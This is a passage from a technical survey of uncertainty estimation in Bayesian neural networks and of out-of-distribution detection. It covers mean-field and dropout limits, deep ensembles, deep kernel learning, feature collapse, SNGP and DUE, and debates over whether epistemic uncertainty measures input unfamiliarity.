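Active learning uses a model to select which examples to label, often those with the highest predictive variance. If the variance is too low in a gap between groups of data, the method never selects examples there, so new labels never correct the model's errors in the gap.

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* tests this on the naval dataset. The dataset has 11,934 examples with 14 input variables, and most of its variation is along a single direction. Each model started with five random examples and then chose 50 more, one at a time. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data, averaged over 20 runs. A model that always predicts the average output has an error of about 1.

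| Method | One hidden layer, chosen | One hidden layer, random | Four hidden layers, chosen | Four hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network, exact | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Under exact inference, choosing examples by variance cut the error to about a third of the error with random examples. With one hidden layer and mean-field inference, choosing by variance made the error six times larger than random selection did. The naval inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin, and the mean-field selections included no examples from the clusters closest to the origin. After all 50 selections, the network's predictive variance was still lowest at inner clusters with no labelled examples and highest at outer clusters with many.

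Dropout failed for a different reason. Its variance did not fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept sampling them. Dropout switches units off at the same rate however many labels arrive, so a hidden unit that the network needs for its fit keeps adding variance. With p = 0.05, an output weight of 2 has a variance of 0.19 even when the data determine its value precisely. Dropout variance can therefore also be high where the model has plenty of data.

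### Two hidden layers can express any variance

A second hidden layer removes the limits. On any bounded region, a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired, under either mean-field inference or dropout that never drops inputs.

The construction for mean-field inference uses two units in the second hidden layer. The earlier layers, which have almost no randomness, make one unit output the desired mean, up to a constant, and the other output the square root of the desired variance. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so this unit gives the network's output the desired variance without changing its mean.

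In the three-unit example, the first layer can compute the triangular bump and pass it to a unit in the second layer. If that unit's output weight has a variance of 0.17, the function variance is 0.17 at the midpoint and zero at the observations. A single random weight is then enough to produce this pattern, which previously required covariances between three weights.

The dropout construction uses two units that are identical except for their output weights, which are 1 and −1. Their outputs cancel when dropout keeps both, so they contribute only when it drops exactly one. Using many copies of the units that carry the mean keeps the remaining randomness small.

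Dropping inputs as well takes away this freedom at any depth. With a single input variable, dropout removes that input with probability p, and the network then gives the same output at every x. If p = 0.05 and the network's mean outputs at two inputs differ by 1, its standard deviation must be at least 0.08 at one of them.

### Training can still lose the variance

In practice, adding layers did not restore the rise in uncertainty between the clusters. The paper trained networks with up to ten hidden layers on the two clusters in the plane and compared their standard deviations with those from exact inference in the infinitely wide network. HMC was practical only with one or two hidden layers, where it closely matched the exact results. Mean-field inference and dropout often gave standard deviations ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. With a narrower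 prior, they were less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at the data.

The variational objective must be at least partly responsible for this, not just a poor starting point for the optimiser. The paper first fitted networks with two hidden layers directly to a reference mean and variance that rose in the gap. It then moved gradually to the usual variational objective and continued training for another 100,000 steps, by which point the rise had disappeared.

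The form of the ELBO suggests why. Its first term depends only on outputs at the training inputs, so variance in the gap doesn't increase it. Its second term penalizes the difference between the approximate posterior and the prior over weights, not over the functions they produce. The two-layer construction needs many weights with almost no randomness, and each of them increases this penalty. Reducing one weight's standard deviation to a hundredth of its prior value adds about 4.1 nats. A distribution that fits the data with fewer precise weights has a higher ELBO, even if it has no uncertainty in the gap. Wild and colleagues cite such failures as one reason to approximate the posterior over functions instead of weights.

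### How far the problem extends to larger networks

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend mean-field inference for deep networks. They accept the theorem for one hidden layer but argue that it is narrower than it seems. It applies only along particular lines, so shifting or rotating the inputs changes where it holds. It also concerns the variance of regression outputs and classifier scores, not the variance of classifier decisions.

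Their strongest objection is that the theorem's bound weakens as the number of input dimensions grows. For a general point in a box centred on the origin, the theorem guarantees only that the variance is no more than the sum of the variances at all the corners. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, so the theorem allows the variance inside to be up to 1,024 times the average at the corners.

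This weakens the theorem for most points in the box, but not for the centre, which lies on a line between two opposite corners. In any number of dimensions, the variance at the centre is at most the sum of the variances at those two corners. Since people usually standardise their inputs, the middle of the data is often near the origin. The objection does not affect the dropout theorem, which covers every straight line.

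Farquhar and colleagues also show a mean-field network whose variance rises in a gap, though less than with HMC. The network has three hidden layers of 100 units each and learned a sine wave from 750 observations on either side of the gap. A network with one hidden layer showed no rise. The example comes from a single training run at a temperature of 65, which they selected from values between 0.1 and 100. The temperature sets the balance between the prior and the data, and ordinary Bayesian inference uses 1. The example proves that such networks exist, which is all they claim, but it does not show how often training finds them.

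They prove that, under mild conditions, a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can match the whole predictive distribution at each input, not just its mean and variance. They warn that the necessary weights may score badly on the ELBO, so variational inference may not find them.

One experiment used HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights to test whether the mean-field assumption is less harmful in deeper networks. It compared how well a Gaussian with full covariance and a Gaussian with independent weights fitted the samples around a single peak of the posterior. The Gaussian with independent weights fitted much worse in shallow networks, but the difference shrank rapidly with depth. However, the HMC runs all started at a mean-field solution, which may have favoured peaks that a mean-field Gaussian fits well. The experiment also compared distributions of weights and did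 not measure predictive variance in a gap between groups of data.

Farquhar and colleagues found that large classifiers lost little accuracy when their weights were treated as independent. On ImageNet, a DenseNet-161 reached 78.6% accuracy with either independent weights or a covariance matrix that kept some of the dependence between them. But the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.046 with independent weights and 0.020 with the covariance matrix. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so these results don't measure how the model behaves in gaps between groups of data.

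The two papers' theorems are compatible, and both papers find that mean-field inference performs poorly on small regression tasks. They differ in how they judge an approximation. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* checks whether the approximation's variance matches that of exact inference with the same prior. Farquhar and colleagues give more weight to results on the large classification tasks for which people use deep networks. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, states this view explicitly and proposes judging an approximation by how useful it is for particular decisions.

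By that standard, ImageNet accuracy is weak evidence that a mean-field variance can detect a gap between groups of data. The small regression experiments test this directly, but it is unclear how far their results apply to images. According to the paper that reports them, the region between the training inputs may occupy very little of a high-dimensional space, so few new inputs may fall there.

### Deep ensembles

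The limits on mean-field inference and dropout do not apply to deep ensembles. Training adjusts all the weights in each member together, so a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. The ensemble's uncertainty in the gap depends on whether its members' predictions still differ there once they all fit the data.

In the three-unit model, suppose every ensemble member uses the same three hidden units, starts with random standard normal output weights and learns by gradient descent from noise-free observations at −1, 1 and 2. The triangular bump is zero at every observation, so each member keeps its random initial amount of the bump, just as unpenalised weights for the black border pixels keep their starting values. The variance across a large ensemble is then 0.17 at the midpoint and zero at the observations, the same as under exact inference.

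With a penalty on large weights, the bump shrinks to zero in every member, as the border weights do. All the members converge on the same function, so the variance is zero everywhere.

Real ensembles fall between these two cases. Their hidden units also start in different places, so the members can bend differently in the gap even with a penalty. But the training objective does not favor such differences, and how much the members disagree depends on the strength of the penalty, the starting weights and the length of training.

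A small ensemble also gives an imprecise estimate of the variance. If the outputs at an input in the gap follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance estimated from five networks has a standard error of about 70% of the true value. At about 9% of such inputs, the estimate would be less than a quarter of the true variance because the five outputs happened to be close together.

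## Distance measured in learned features

Even with exact inference and a well-chosen length scale, a GP can measure distance in a way that has little to do with familiarity. Suppose a picture of the digit 1 is a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide on black. Moving the stroke two pixels sideways changes 80 pixels, which gives a distance of √80, or 8.9, from the original. Erasing the stroke changes only 40 pixels, a distance of 6.3. A kernel on raw pixels therefore treats a blank image as more familiar than a slightly shifted 1. Text has a similar problem, since "Will it rain tomorrow?" shares more words with "Will it matter tomorrow?" than with "Do I need an umbrella?", which is closer in meaning.

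Many methods therefore apply the kernel to a network's features h(x), usually the outputs of its last hidden layer:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2l²)

A network that has learned to recognise digits should produce similar features for both versions of the 1. Deep kernel learning trains the network's weights together with the kernel's parameters. Such a model can produce a variance with one pass through one network, whereas a deep ensemble has to run several networks.

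### Feature collapse

The variance now depends on x only through h(x), so two inputs with the same features get the same variance, however different they look. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls it feature collapse when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. It can happen because training rewards a network only for keeping differences that help with its task.

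If training produces the single feature h(x₁, x₂) = x₁, inputs that differ only in x₂ are at distance zero. With one observation at (0, 0), a length scale and prior variance of 1, and a noise variance of 0.01, the function variance is 0.01 both at the observation and at (0, 100). A GP on the raw coordinates would give 1.00 at (0, 100).

If the output doesn't depend on x₂, the prediction at (0, 100) is good and the low variance is justified, though it doesn't show that the input is unfamiliar. But x₂ may matter even though it never varied in the training data. In that case, a BNN's uncertainty about the weight on x₂ would remain, as it did for the black border pixels. Deep kernel learning picks one value for each network weight, so its variance doesn't include this uncertainty.

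Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the effect in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points, then plotted the features of a grid of other points. Without constraints, the network mapped the plane onto a single line, and the features of a point far from both clusters overlapped with those of one cluster.

A GP cannot undo this afterwards. Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that a GP cannot detect OOD inputs if its kernel overestimates their similarity to the training data.

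### Overfitting through the marginal likelihood

Deep kernel learning usually chooses the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I|

The first term measures the fit to the outputs, and the second penalises complexity. If training can also adjust the overall scale of the kernel and the noise, the first term equals −n/2 at the optimum, whatever the features are. Only a smaller determinant can then raise the marginal likelihood, and one way to shrink the determinant is to move the features of training inputs closer together.

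If two training inputs both have the output 1 and the noise variance is 1% of the prior variance, moving their features from far apart to the same point and refitting the scale raises the log marginal likelihood by 2.65. The same move lowers it by 2.65 when the outputs are 1 and −1. The objective therefore pushes the features of training inputs with equal outputs towards a single point.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute feature collapse to the determinant. However, the determinant involves only the training inputs, so an unfamiliar input's position in feature space still depends on how the network behaves away from them.

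*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) reports that using the marginal likelihood to fit a network's many weights can cause overfitting, even though people often trust it to prevent overfitting because its penalty favours simple functions. The overfitting can be worse than in an ordinary network. The paper finds that a fully Bayesian treatment, which also averages over the network's weights, can avoid the problem. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) reports that a deep kernel can overfit while its complexity appears low. This is possible because the determinant measures how freely functions can vary once the features are fixed, but not how freely training could choose the features.

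*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and Salakhutdinov, 2025), by the researchers who introduced deep kernel learning, notes that there are several other ways to estimate a deep kernel, such as training the network first and then freezing it. Freezing stops the marginal likelihood from changing the features, but the initial training may already have discarded differences that a detector needs.

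### A lower and an upper limit on distances

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, begin with a worst-case argument. Let q be the probability that an input comes from the training domain, and suppose we know nothing about the labels outside it. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is then

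q · (the model's prediction) + (1 − q) · (equal probability for every class)

If a ten-class model assigns a label a probability of 90% and q is 0.5, the combined probability is 50%. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can estimate q only with a good measure of distance from the training data.

Their formal definition ties uncertainty to the average squared distance from the training data, which can be smaller in a gap between groups of data than at the data themselves. With equal groups at −1 and 1, the average is 2 at either group but 1 at the midpoint. The RBF kernel they actually use depends mostly on nearby training inputs and does not have this fault.

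To make distances between features meaningful, they require

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The left side rules out collapse. The feature h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ violates it, because a shift in x₂ moves the input but not the feature. The right side stops a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way.

Networks with residual connections can meet this condition. A residual block outputs its input plus a correction, x + g(x). Suppose the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. The corrections then can't cancel the whole difference between the inputs, so the block multiplies their distance by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. These bounds multiply from block to block, so with α = 0.5 and twelve blocks, distances could still shrink to 0.0002 of their original size or grow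 130-fold.

Spectral normalisation keeps α small. At every training step, it estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If this factor exceeds a limit c, the method scales the matrix down until the factor equals c.

### SNGP and DUE

Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), combines these constraints with an RBF Gaussian process that replaces the output layer. It approximates the Gaussian process with 1,024 random Fourier features and a Laplace approximation over their weights. In this approximation, a training example reduces the variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the class in question. One example at 50% counts about as much as 25 examples at 99%, so the variance depends on the model's confidence on its training data as well as on where the data lie.

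They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also trained a language model, BERT, to sort chatbot requests into 150 types, and tested it on requests that fit none of them. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), where higher is better. A random detector's AUPR equals the share of OOD inputs in the test, so the columns are not comparable.

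| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10, OOD: SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, OOD: CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100, OOD: SVHN | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.733 |
| GP layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.831 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.880 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.862 |

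SNGP did best in every column. The GP layer alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in three of them, but when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against SVHN, only the combination of the GP layer and spectral normalization helped.

On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 0.153 for the ordinary network, 0.090 for SNGP and 0.087 for the ensemble. SNGP was better calibrated than the ordinary network on these images, but its average difference was still five times the 0.018 it had on undamaged images.

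These results do not test the predictive variance alone. For the image detection tasks, Liu and colleagues scored inputs with a Dempster–Shafer measure, computed from the logits, because it worked better in practice. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on the same method, says that distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary both matter, and that SNGP's averaged prediction combines the two.

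Van Amersfoort and colleagues' model, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), keeps the constraints on the network but replaces the random Fourier features with inducing inputs placed in the feature space. This addresses the variance starvation described earlier. They compared DUE with SNGP on a regression task with no training inputs between −3 and 3. SNGP's error bars in that region were wide with a thousand observations elsewhere. With a million, they were as narrow as they were at the data, while DUE's stayed wide.

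For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD data, they measured these AUROCs:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Wide ResNet | 0.932 |
| SNGP | 0.940 |
| DUE | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.967 |

SNGP's advantage over the ordinary network is only 0.008 here, about the size of the standard errors. This doesn't contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, who used a different metric and a different score, but the two sets of results suggest that the size of the benefit depends heavily on such choices.

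Van Amersfoort and colleagues also compared two older deep-kernel methods with and without the constraints. For one method, the AUROC was 0.498 without them and 0.959 with them. For the other, it was 0.876 without and 0.958 with. But the unconstrained versions used a different architecture, VGG-19, which has no residual connections. An ordinary Wide ResNet reaches 0.932, so much of the gain may come from the architecture rather than from spectral normalisation.

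A medical regression task tests the variance more directly. DUE predicted how much a treatment would help each infant in a dataset of about 750 cases, and referred the cases with the highest variance to an expert. When the models referred 10% of cases, choosing the most uncertain ones instead of a random sample reduced DUE's error on the rest from 0.91 to 0.48, and an ensemble's from 1.14 to 0.76. In a harder version with covariate shift, where the models referred half the cases, DUE's error fell from 1.63 to 1.05 and the ensemble's from 1.74 to 1.19. The variance was useful for finding predictions likely to be wrong, which is related to finding unfamiliar patients but is a different task.

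### Does preserving input distance preserve the right differences?

Liu and colleagues state their condition in terms of a distance that reflects meaning, but spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch Euclidean distance. For the first layer of an image network, this is the distance between the pixel values of two images.

If L₁ and L₂ were both 1, the features would preserve pixel distances exactly, and the blank image would again be closer to the original digit than the shifted copy is. To bring the shifted copy closer than the blank image, the network has to shrink some distances much more than others, so L₁ must be well below L₂. A wider range between them gives the network more freedom to learn useful distances, but also to bring an unfamiliar input close to a familiar one.

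Liu and colleagues argue that the upper limit prevents the features from changing too much in response to meaningless changes in pixels, while the lower limit keeps them sensitive to meaningful ones. But the lower limit applies to every change, including a small shift of the digit, which the network should ignore. Choosing which differences to keep requires knowledge about the task or likely OOD inputs, which the condition doesn't provide.

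The practical models don't satisfy the condition everywhere. DUE sets c to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Two such layers in one residual block could stretch distances ninefold, but the proof requires α to be below 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the downsampling steps in their network also break the condition.

A more basic limit is that DUE's network reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. Any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs identical features. Liu and colleagues note that a large reduction in dimension can still approximately preserve distances, which is plausible for photographs if they vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways. But an unfamiliar input may differ from the photographs in exactly the ways that the reduction ignores.

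### Gaussian-process scores on trained classifiers

Other methods fit a GP to the features of a trained network without changing the network. Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, take 32 features from an intermediate layer of a trained classifier. For each class, they fit a GP that predicts the classifier's score for that class from these features, using only training images of that class.

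The detector evaluates a new image with the GP of its predicted class. Far from the training features, the GP's mean returns to zero and its variance rises to the prior value. The detector measures the average KL divergence between the GP's prediction for the new image and the predictions for held-out familiar images, so both the mean and the variance affect the score. It flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold. The familiar images alone determine this threshold, so the detector needs no OOD examples.

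Chen and colleagues prove that the detector flags every image whose features are far enough from those of the training images. This guarantee does not cover feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar image has features close to those of the training images.

With MNIST digits as the familiar data, the detector accepted 95.5% of new digits. It flagged 75.6% of clothing images and practically all images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. It did much worse with ten ImageNet classes as the familiar data. It accepted 94.6% of new images from those classes, but flagged 51% of the images in the easiest OOD dataset and only 18% of house numbers from SVHN. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large variation within each class of real objects.

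Their comparisons with other methods are doubtful. Each AUROC they report for their own method equals the average of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged at one threshold, which is not a true AUROC. For clothing, the average of 95.5% and 75.6% gives 0.855. On ImageNet, they also report AUROCs between 0.02 and 0.09 for the energy score, a well-known competing method. Reversing the sign of a score that far below chance would make it an excellent detector, so the set-up probably contains an error.

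### Probes of internal representations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to find out whether those activations represent a particular concept. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) replaces this classifier with a GP, so that the probe also estimates the epistemic uncertainty of its answer.

They illustrate this with olives. Their probe gave an olive a 57% chance of being a fruit, because people disagree about whether it is one, and had high confidence in that figure. It gave an olive on a tree a 91% chance of being a "blicket", a made-up word for an olive in a martini glass, but with low confidence because there was little evidence. The first case corresponds to noise in the labels and the second to function variance.

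The probe's kernel is close to the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, which amounts to a prior over linear functions of the rescaled activations. Such a kernel has finitely many features, but the probes for the large networks used at most 18 labelled examples, far too few to determine all the linear function's weights.

Wang and colleagues used the variance itself to detect OOD inputs. They built ten two-class tasks from ImageNet and probed two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and CoCa. The GP probe did about as well as the best of four other methods on each task. However, the OOD images were uniform random noise, which is much easier to detect than a photograph of an unfamiliar object.

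Their experiments also give evidence on what information training discards. They trained networks on computer-generated images of a single object in a coloured room. A network trained to recognise only the object's shape and size still represented colour well, probably because it needed colour to separate the object from the background. A network trained to recognise only colours represented shape and size poorly. A GP on the second network's features would have little chance of detecting an object with a new shape, although the same GP on the first network's features might.

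### Tests from 2026

Lin, Patane and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, give an example in which a sparse GP separates two similar datasets poorly. They combined the GP with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and scored images from CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The scores ranged only from about 0.306 to 0.319, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. They use this example to motivate their own method, so it may not show the best that a sparse GP can do.

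Their method puts the GP on the network's weights and scores an image by how poorly a set of learned directions reproduces its features and gradients. With ImageNet as the familiar data, they report AUROCs of 99.9% against both SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their proof that the method separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs assumes a condition on the learned directions and the approximation error. They acknowledge that they can't prove it holds for unknown OOD data and rely on measurements instead.

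*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests whether tighter groups of features make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class towards their centre. Ray then scored images partly by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a class centre relative to how widely the features spread in each direction. The penalty improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937.

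This is what one would expect if the penalty removed differences within a class that help identify unfamiliar images, but the effect is small and comes from one network and one training set. Ray's detector also scored higher than deep ensembles (0.948 against 0.883), but the comparison isn't fair because the detector's final stage was trained on 5,000 SVHN images and the test included other SVHN images.

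## Why uncertainty about the answer differs from unfamiliarity of the input

A classifier can assign a label with high or low confidence whether or not the input resembles its training data. The table gives an example of each combination for a classifier trained only on cars and trucks.

| | Sure of the label | Unsure of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A truck seen clearly from the side | A distant vehicle that could be either |
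| Unfamiliar input | A dog that the classifier confidently calls a truck | A boat that looks partly like a car and partly like a truck |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs has to separate the table's rows (familiar and unfamiliar inputs), but uncertainty scores separate its columns (certain and uncertain answers). Mutual information helps with the distant vehicle but not with the dog.

Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. Its confidence on the dogs covered the same range as its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold on confidence could separate them. They tested only one network, and the members of an ensemble might have disagreed about some of the dogs. But every member would have learned from the same cars and trucks, and a network can tell those apart without learning what distinguishes a dog from a truck.

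### Two candidate functions

Regression has the same problem, even with exact inference and a correct prior. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model with two candidate functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and lie in a bounded region. Once the data rule out h, the function variance is zero everywhere, including where there are no data.

Suppose h is one unit above g everywhere, the two are equally probable at first, and the noise variance is 1. The function variance is then 0.25 at every input. Twenty observations typically favour g by odds of about 22,000 to 1, which reduces the function variance to 0.00005 at every input, including those a thousand units from the data.

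The low variance is justified here. If g and h are the only candidates, ruling out h leaves g as the correct function, even a thousand units from the data. An input there is still as unfamiliar as it was before h was ruled out.

The result would change if g and h were equal wherever the data lie and differed only elsewhere. No amount of data from that region could then distinguish them, so the variance outside it would stay at 0.25. Function variance therefore identifies unfamiliar inputs only if the prior contains functions that agree on the training data and disagree away from them.

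### Does more data remove the signal?

Li and colleagues give a more general argument that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities. It has four steps:

1. As in-distribution data accumulate, the posterior over the model's parameters contracts, until in the limit it contains a single set of parameters.
2. A single set of parameters can't disagree with itself, so the mutual information is then zero for every input.
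3. OOD inputs exist however much in-distribution data the model has seen.
4. A correct measure of unfamiliarity would therefore still be high for those inputs.

Even perfectly computed epistemic uncertainty therefore does not measure unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues add that Bayesian methods and ensembles become worse at detecting OOD inputs as they are trained on more in-distribution data.

The first step holds for a model with a fixed set of features if the data determine all the weights. The straight-line model with a flat prior has a function variance of 0.05 + x²/180 after twenty observations at −3 and 3, and 0.0005 + x²/18,000 after two thousand. At x = 6, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0025.

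A detector can still work after this change, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. The variance at x = 6 is 2.5 times the variance at x = 3 both before and after the extra data. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector would no longer flag x = 6, but it would still flag it with a threshold recalculated from familiar inputs.

Total uncertainty behaves differently because it also includes the noise, which increasingly determines the ranking as the function variance shrinks. Li and colleagues used a score of this kind in their experiment, the averaged probability of the most probable class. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, fitted a final layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and applied a Laplace approximation to that layer. With more training data, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single set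 of weights.

This shows that function variance eventually stops affecting the classifier's confidence, but not that function variance or mutual information would rank the inputs worse. For two classes and a small logit variance v, the mutual information is approximately v·p(1 − p)/2 nats, where p is the predicted probability. With a hundred times as much data, v is about a hundred times smaller for every input, so the ranking stays much the same. Mutual information has a different weakness at any amount of data. When p is 0.999, p(1 − p) is only 0.001, so an input that the classifier confidently mislabels gets a low score even if v is large.

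The first step fails for models whose functions can vary freely away from the data. With the Matérn kernel exp(−distance/l) and a one-dimensional input, predictions beyond the edge of the data depend only on the nearest observation. At three length scales (3l) past that edge, the variance is at least 99.75% of the prior variance, even with infinitely many observations inside the data region.

An RBF kernel behaves almost the same way in practice. If all the observations lie at one input, then no matter how many there are, the variance three length scales away stays above 99.98% of the prior variance. The exception is the limit described earlier, in which observations that fill a whole region eventually remove the variance everywhere.

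Neural networks can also remain uncertain about some inputs however much similar data is added. Training on a million more MNIST digits with black borders would leave the weights on the border pixels at their prior, so a Bayesian network would still have a high variance on an image with a bright border.

Li and colleagues are therefore right that uncertainty about the answer differs from unfamiliarity of the input. They also claim that more data makes detection of unfamiliar inputs worse, but whether it does depends on the model and the score.

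### What "epistemic" means

The argument uses a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a current version with two claims. Someone who knew the exact label probabilities at an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, and this uncertainty is expected to shrink as training data accumulate. Several papers from 2026 dispute whether the two claims are compatible.

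Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that uncertainty about the answer and unfamiliarity of the input can conflict. Young's example has two regions, A and B, and a hidden fair coin. Each label in region A is a separate coin flip, unrelated to the hidden coin. Every label in region B equals the result of the hidden coin. All the training data come from region A.

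The training data carry no information about the hidden coin, so the mutual information between the coin and a label in region B is one bit, however large the dataset grows. All the uncertainty there is therefore epistemic by the standard measure, even though none of it meets the standard definition, because more training data never reduce it. However, one observation from region B would remove the uncertainty completely.

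Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from another source would remove. The boundary is gradual in practice. If one training input in a thousand comes from region B, a hundred observations leave 0.90 bits of uncertainty on average, and five thousand leave less than 0.01.

Additional data from the usual source can increase the uncertainty elsewhere. In another of Young's examples, a function has one of two possible scales outside the training region, and the data inside it do not determine which. As the number of observations grew from 2 to 32, the mutual information at a point just outside the region rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. Both scales predict values centred near zero when there are few observations, but their predictions move apart as observations are added, so not knowing the scale adds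 more uncertainty to the prediction.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs uncertainty that only data from outside the training region can remove, because that uncertainty stays high where there are no training data. A model has it only if its prior allows for differences between regions that can't be seen in the training data. A posterior over the hidden coin represents these differences, while a model that assumes one rule for both regions excludes them.

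Young also shows that an ensemble can miss this uncertainty. Eight small networks learned a noisy version of the task from many examples in which the hidden coin varied. The true mutual information was 0.368 nats, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. Every network had learned the correct average prediction of 50/50, so they agreed. The total entropy of that prediction was still at its maximum.

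Ordinary deep ensembles train on a single dataset, and a different result applies to them. For linear models with more weights than observations and no penalty on the weights, Young proves that the ensemble variance at an input x is

α²·‖part of x at right angles to every training input‖²

where α² is the variance of the random starting weights. The exact posterior variance has the same form, with the prior variance of the weights in place of α². If α is twice the prior's standard deviation, the ensemble overstates the variance fourfold. Young presents this as a failure of ensembles to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is correct for its size. The factor is the same for every input, though, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the posterior does.

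In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) objects to the same definition for a different reason. Large networks can represent one function with many sets of weights. If the true function is a single ReLU unit h(x), a network with two such units can reproduce it as c·h(x) + (1 − c)·h(x), for any c between 0 and 1. Unlimited data can identify the function but not c, so the posterior over the weights never contracts to a point. This remaining uncertainty contradicts the first step of Li and colleagues' argument as they state it, but it doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs, because every value of c gives the same prediction.

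Rügamer proposes including this leftover weight uncertainty in the measure of epistemic uncertainty, through the total variance of the weights. That total is the same for every input, so it can't distinguish a familiar image from an unfamiliar one.

The split between noise and ignorance depends on the model, so adding measurements can also change the epistemic uncertainty at an input without making that input more or less familiar. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random in a model that leaves out the die's motion but predictable in one that includes it in enough detail.

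### What a classifier's features leave out

Li and colleagues tested how often these differences matter with real images. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the OOD inputs. The model classified the three training classes with 95% accuracy, but the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', an example of feature collapse. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

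They then estimated how much of the problem comes from the features and how much from the score. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of OOD images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples, which a detector normally doesn't have. On the harder OOD datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. With features from the largest network they tested, trained on 142 million images, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the standard 1,000.

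The oracle's remaining error, which Li and colleagues call irreducible, is the error of a linear classifier on one layer's features. A nonlinear classifier or features from an earlier layer might do better. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, compared linear and nonlinear classifiers of this kind and found an average AUROC difference of only 0.023. This suggests that nonlinearity adds little, at least for materials.

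The oracle still did much better than the ordinary detectors. Much of the difference came from features irrelevant to the particular OOD images. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But they needed the OOD images to find these directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

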